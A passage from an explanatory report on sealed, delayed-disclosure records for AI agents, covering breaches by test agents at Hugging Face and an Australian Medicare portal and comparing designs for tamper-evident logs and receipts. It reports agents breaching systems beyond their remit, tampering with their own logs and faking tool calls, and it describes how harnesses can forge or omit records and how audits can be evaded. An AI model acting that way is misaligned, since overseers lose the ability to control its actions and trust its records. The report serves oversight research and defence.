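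OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but METR didn't check it because OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside METR's remit. OpenAI's claim also doesn't cover whether staff would then have stopped the test.

The attack on Hugging Face was over by 14 July, so OpenAI's failure to recognise its own agents for another week didn't give them more time inside Hugging Face's systems. But on 19 July, agents in a later test found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. If OpenAI had traced the attack on 14 July, it could have removed the keys and code before that test.

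After the alert that day, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the machine running the service. The disclosure delay was close to zero, and almost all the loss came from the time OpenAI needed to understand the alert and respond.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. The gap of at least three months for the earliest breach includes both the time Anthropic took to notice it and the time it then took to disclose it.

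One of the AI models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Stopping the AI model would not have removed the package from those systems or prevented new downloads. In the simple model, harm ends when someone stops the agent, so it would underestimate the harm from delay here.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a data portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. They obtained unpublished statistics but, according to OpenAI, no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack.

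Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives more exact times, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place between 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June (18 June UTC). OpenAI had an internal record of it by 12 August. It emailed the government on 10 September, 83 days after the access, and officials saw the email the next day. Up to 54 of those 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards.

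OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He now thinks it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

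A live monitor would have had to stop the agents within that hour in June, because nobody could take back the statistics afterwards. The same agents did no further known damage to the portal while the government waited. But the delay left the agency exposed to further harm, because for 83 days it didn't know that it had a weakness to fix. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so other people could probably have got in too.

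Earlier detection by OpenAI would probably have had only a limited benefit. The company waited at least 29 days after it had a record of the breach, so finding it in June might only have started that wait sooner. The agency had a more direct reason to act than OpenAI did, because the weakness was in its own portal.

A supporter of delayed disclosure could argue that a sealed record would have served Australia better. If the agents' software had encrypted a record of the access for the agency, with a 30-day time-lock, the agency could have read it on 19 July, 53 days before OpenAI's email. The software would have needed to recognise whose portal the agents had entered and get the record to the right people, and someone there would have had to read it. But the delay would have ended on a fixed date, whether or not OpenAI had noticed the breach or felt ready to discuss it.

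## Whether the sealed record is complete and can be opened

The Australian agency would have learned of the breach from a time-locked record only if the agents' software had recorded the access. Every scheme for delayed disclosure has this limit. A commitment protects entries from later changes, but it doesn't prove that the software entered every action or that any entry was true. Suppose the pump agent makes three bids and its software commits to only two, leaving out one for $56,000. When the auditor opens the two entries on day nine, they match their commitments, and the auditor can't tell that a bid is missing. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the software numbers only the bids it records. The software could also have recorded the third bid as $49,000, and that false entry would match its commitment too.

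The auditor therefore needs to know who wrote the record, and whether anyone else kept another one.

### Who writes the record

An agent that writes its own record can leave things out or make things up. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with their logs, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* reports that agents also had limited success faking tool calls.

More often, the record is written by the harness, the software that carries messages between the model and its tools. Whoever controls the harness can change what it writes. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) proposes having a separate platform sign the entries. This prevents the agent from forging them, but the company that runs the platform could still do so.

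Other companies also have some of the information. The supplier knows what the pump agent offered, and if the manufacturer rents its AI model, the company hosting the model has processed every message.

| Writer | What it can record | How the record can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own actions and stated reasons | The agent omits or invents entries |
| The harness | Messages between the model and its tools | A bug drops messages, or the operator alters the software |
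| A separate program run by the operator | Whatever passes through it | The agent gets around it, or the operator switches it off |
| The party on the receiving end | Its own dealings with the agent | It issues no record, or colludes with the operator |
| The company hosting the model | Everything the model received and wrote | It has no record of what happened outside the model |

### What a reader can tell from the harness's record

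*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept only an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 kept nothing comparable. An AI model made these judgments from the source code. A second model from another company also found that no framework met the standard, and disagreed only about partial credit for one.

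The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the records still looked orderly.

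To find out whether careful readers would notice, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, using models from three companies, for 364 runs in all. AI readers given the records of the first 140 runs could name the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of them, so the records were useful. But the readers were much worse at spotting tampering. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals:

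| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had kept fixing their method of altering records until a strong model could no longer pick out the altered copy when shown both, so cruder tampering would probably be easier to spot. Omissions were hard to detect even for readers who knew to look for problems. When asked directly whether each of aider's records was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones.

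The AI readers were also too confident. They overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words.

An auditor who opens the pump records on day nine has the same problem as these readers. If the harness left out the $56,000 bid, the auditor is unlikely to discover it by reading the rest more closely.

### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues had much better results with a second record, kept by a program outside the harness. The program logged every request to the model, every reply, every process that started and every file that changed. Simple software compared this record with the harness's own. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was a fabrication or a rewrite.

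In 84 runs whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no false fabrications in the 84 unaltered records, but did find 15 from which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers exempted more kinds of text that harnesses legitimately add.

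A harness can also give the model false results. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The log of processes still showed the failure, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs where a software test had failed.

The researchers assumed that the company running the ledger was honest. To check that company, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The study covers only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. The ledger records only a success or failure code for the last tool result in a run.

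A second record would suit a sealed system. The ledger would contain the pump bids, so the manufacturer would have to seal it too. But a program could compare the two records immediately and report to the auditor only whether they matched. The auditor could learn on day one that a bid was missing and still wait until day nine to read the others.

### Recording at the agent's end

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that comes close to the sealed record the pump manufacturer needs. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It encrypts this content and logs only its hash and a few details, such as the time and the tool's name. As in the email system described earlier, the hash would need a random value to hide a guessable price.

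The recorder lets the manufacturer open one entry and keep its neighbours shut. It derives the keys in steps:

1. A master secret produces a key for each batch of, say, 100 entries.
2. Each batch key produces a separate key for every entry in the batch.
3. The manufacturer gives the auditor the keys to the entries under investigation.

The derivation is one-way, so the auditor can't compute the batch key from an entry's key. But if a court orders the manufacturer to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can read all 100 entries. The recorder has no timer, though the manufacturer could add one by encrypting the entry keys to a future drand round.

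At the end of each batch, the recorder publishes a single hash on a blockchain. In tests on artificial logs, a hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. In a negotiation, the final entry could be the winning bid. Sealing each batch in a Merkle tree detected those changes. Only the published hashes revealed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two versions and shows them to different people.

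An intruder can still rewrite any entries the recorder hasn't yet published. If the agent takes one action a second and the recorder publishes entries in batches of 100, there are 100 seconds between publications. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds but raise the estimated blockchain fees for 100,000 entries from $2.30 to $22.95. These estimates are for a cheap network that runs on top of Ethereum. Publishing the same entries on Ethereum itself, in batches of 100, would cost about $6,885.

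The design explicitly does not aim for a complete record. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log, and the operator can drop an entry before the batch closes without anyone being able to tell.

*Right to History*, whose approval system appeared earlier, does claim completeness, but only for actions that the agent has permission and enough computing budget to take. In one test, an agent attempted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and the log recorded only the other 15. The software blocked the five, so they did no harm, but an auditor would want to know that the pump agent had tried five times to get into the payroll system.

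The software also relies on what the agent reports. The agent runs programs itself and then submits hashes of their inputs and outputs. The software checks the format of these hashes, but not whether they correspond to anything real. Somebody with full control of the computer can also stop the software and rebuild the log. As defences, the paper suggests running the software in protected hardware and publishing its hashes elsewhere, but leaves both to future work.

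### Draft standards

Several people have proposed standard formats for such records in Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

The proposal closest to this subject is *PSI AI Agent Action Sealing and Liability Protocol* (Singh, 2026), which expires on 19 January 2027. It proposes sealing agents' actions to create a record of "who instructed what, when, and what actually happened". A seal can preserve an account of these events, but the account's accuracy depends on who wrote it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with a hash chain and optional signatures, and has the same limit.

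Two other drafts address the gaps more directly. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) would record blocked, denied and timed-out actions as well as successful ones, and would distinguish sending a request from observing its result. The pump auditor could then see the attempts on the payroll system, and could tell whether the supplier had accepted a bid or the agent had only sent it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* would have several parties generate audit records, which the auditor might be able to compare.

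### Committing to a single decision

Armogida's *ClawCommit*, a small, working open-source tool built for a hackathon, posts a commitment to an AI decision on a public blockchain, covering the prompt, the model's output and the model's version. The operator can publish the originals later.

Revealing a decision makes it public permanently, which would suit a decision to approve new code better than a confidential bid.

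The project calls its check "deterministic replay", but the check recomputes the hash and doesn't run the model again. The operator supplies everything that goes into the hash, so a match doesn't show that the named model produced the output. An operator could write "approve" by hand and commit to that output.

### Receipts from the other side

In *Notarized Agents*, the services an agent deals with record its actions. The agent carries a digital pass that contains its owner's public key and is signed by the issuer. A service checks the signature, carries out the request, encrypts a receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted receipt and sends it to a public log. The agent can't swap in another key without invalidating the signature on the pass, or forge a receipt without the service's signing key.

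This arrangement suits the pump sale unusually well. The supplier already knows the bids, so asking it for receipts reveals nothing new. But the receipts contain only hashes of what the agent sent and received, so a receipt for the $56,000 bid would prove the amount only to someone who also had the text of the bid. The public log also shows which service signed each receipt, so a rival could see that a particular supplier was busy, and might be able to link several receipts to the same agent.

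An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service can help hide an action by issuing a false receipt. The log can also omit entries. If it holds 20 receipts for the pump agent and returns only 10, those 10 will still pass every check. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or have suppliers send each receipt to several logs, but both take more storage and work.

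According to the paper, no service issues these receipts, and none currently has a reason to start. A large manufacturer could make receipts a condition of doing business, but a small one probably couldn't.

The running costs of all these designs are low. The blockchain fees are estimates and vary with market prices.

| Design | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second ledger (Dai and colleagues) | Storage of 2.78 times the size of the harness's records | The content of the last tool result |
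| Flight recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, plus $2.30 in fees per 100,000 entries | Any action that bypasses the recorder |
| Local log (*Right to History*) | Up to about 1.3 milliseconds per typical action, with a limit of about 400 actions a second | Blocked actions, and anything the agent doesn't report |
| Receipts (*Notarized Agents*) | 0.45 milliseconds to create, 0.28 to check, and 467 bytes each | Dealings with services that issue no receipts |
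| Public commitment (Armogida) | About $0.25 to commit to a decision and reveal it | Any decision the operator doesn't commit to |

### Refusal and lost keys

Even a complete record is useless if nobody can open it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that a published hash doesn't give an auditor the content, the proof or the key. Their system works when the operator cooperates with the audit, but a company with something to hide may not.

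If the auditor receives each encrypted record at the time of the action, with the key locked to a drand round, the manufacturer can't refuse to open it later. But this also fixes the opening date, and the record may still be junk. The auditor can test for junk by asking the manufacturer to open a random sample of sealed records early. If a tenth of a large set is junk, an auditor who tests 20 records has an 88% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if the manufacturer has spoiled only one record in 1,000, the one for the $56,000 bid, the chance of finding it with 20 tests is 2%. Each test also ends the confidentiality of the record it opens.

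*Notarized Agents* suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well as the owner, so that the regulator could read it without the owner's help. But the regulator could then read it immediately, so the owner would have to trust the regulator with live bids. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could put up a deposit that others could claim by proving fraud. A similar deposit could discourage a company from refusing to open the record, but it would have to exceed whatever the company stood to lose by opening it, and the money would sit idle in the meantime.

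Keys can also be lost by accident. If the owner in *Notarized Agents* loses the private key, all past receipts become permanently unreadable, and the current version has no way to recover them. Dividing a key among several people can reduce this risk if the record can be opened without every share. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing their share before the opening. If any three of five holders can open the record, the chance that it can't be opened is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single holder. If all five are needed, the chance rises to 23%.

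A record can also fail to match its commitment even if nobody has tampered with it. If the software saved a bid as "48000" and a later version exports it as "48,000.00", the hashes will differ. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends fixing one exact format, including the order of fields and the treatment of dates and attachments, before hashing. This takes little work at the start, but the company has to keep the format or the original files for as long as any record stays sealed.

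### Colluding key-holders and companies that close

Key-holders who collude can read a record early, and may leave no trace. Even if the software must log every opening, enough holders can avoid the log by combining their shares of the key on their own computer. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If any two of five holders can open the record, there is a 2.3% chance that enough of them are corrupt to leak it. Requiring three reduces this to about 0.1%. But holders who work together, or whom the same rival has approached, are not independent, so the real risk could be much higher. Choosing holders from different organisations helps, though it makes an emergency opening slower to arrange.

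Protected hardware could hold the shares and release them only after logging the request, much as CORDE logs data before it leaves a protected environment. The auditor would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

If the manufacturer goes out of business, its keys, storage and staff may all disappear. The published hashes would survive, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that without another copy of the content, they prove only that a log existed. The remedy is again to deposit the encrypted records with the auditor as the agent acts. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 entries take up about 51 megabytes, so the records need little storage unless they include large files.

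To open the record, the auditor needs a key that doesn't depend on the manufacturer. A drand round provides one if the network is still running. Outside law firms could hold shares of a key as a backup, but they would charge fees and create another way for the record to leak.

A long delay makes it more likely that the record will be incomplete or impossible to open. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, so that rule alone wouldn't preserve a record sealed for a year. A contract for delayed disclosure should require everyone who holds a copy, including the model provider, to keep it until some time after the opening.

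### Records too large to read

Verifying a large record is much faster than reading it. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At the speeds reported in *Notarized Agents*, an ordinary laptop could verify 70,000 receipts in about 22 seconds. A person who spent one minute reading each message or file would need about 29 working weeks.

Well-organised records are easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the moment when a safety rule had assessed a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field in their structured log returned only the relevant entry, though the structured entries took up 75% more space. The researchers wrote the queries knowing what they had planted, whereas the pump auditor may not know what to look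 for.

The company could instead record only what seems important. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes publishing high-impact events individually and handling routine messages in batches, or leaving some out. This saves money and exposes less private information, but someone has to decide in advance which messages matter. The pump agent's remark that the factory would close without the pumps would probably have counted as routine.

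An AI model can read the whole record, and the readers in *Hearsay* explained well what had gone wrong, but they were poor at judging whether the record was genuine. The auditor should therefore compare the record with a second one before asking an AI model to interpret it.

### Whom the auditor must trust until the opening

While the pump records are sealed, the auditor can check that commitments keep arriving, that they are numbered in order and that the manufacturer publishes its hashes on time. If suppliers issue receipts, the auditor can also ask each supplier how many bids it received and compare the totals with the manufacturer's commitments. If a supplier reports three bids but the commitments cover only two, the auditor has a reason to intervene before day nine.

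These checks work only if the supplier or another outside witness is honest. *Notarized Agents* assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is neither corrupt nor hacked, because if they all collude with the operator, the owner can't detect records they invent. A supplier that has just sold $50,000 worth of pumps for $56,000 may not want to help. The company hosting the model has less at stake in the deal, but it may still want to protect a customer or hide a fault in its model.

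The auditor also has to trust that the manufacturer's software encrypts the real record, and that the key-holders or the drand network will keep the record shut until day nine and then open it. Random tests and backup keys reduce this reliance but don't remove it.

The manufacturer is the hardest party to do without, because it decides which systems the agent can reach. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The auditor could compare that proof with a published version of the program instead of taking the manufacturer's word that nobody had altered it. The researchers haven't built this, and they note that someone could steal the hardware's signing key or find a way around the hardware. If the agent also has an email account that nobody connected to the recorder, the auditor will know nothing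 about the bids the agent sends from that account, even if the proof is valid and the commitments arrive in order.
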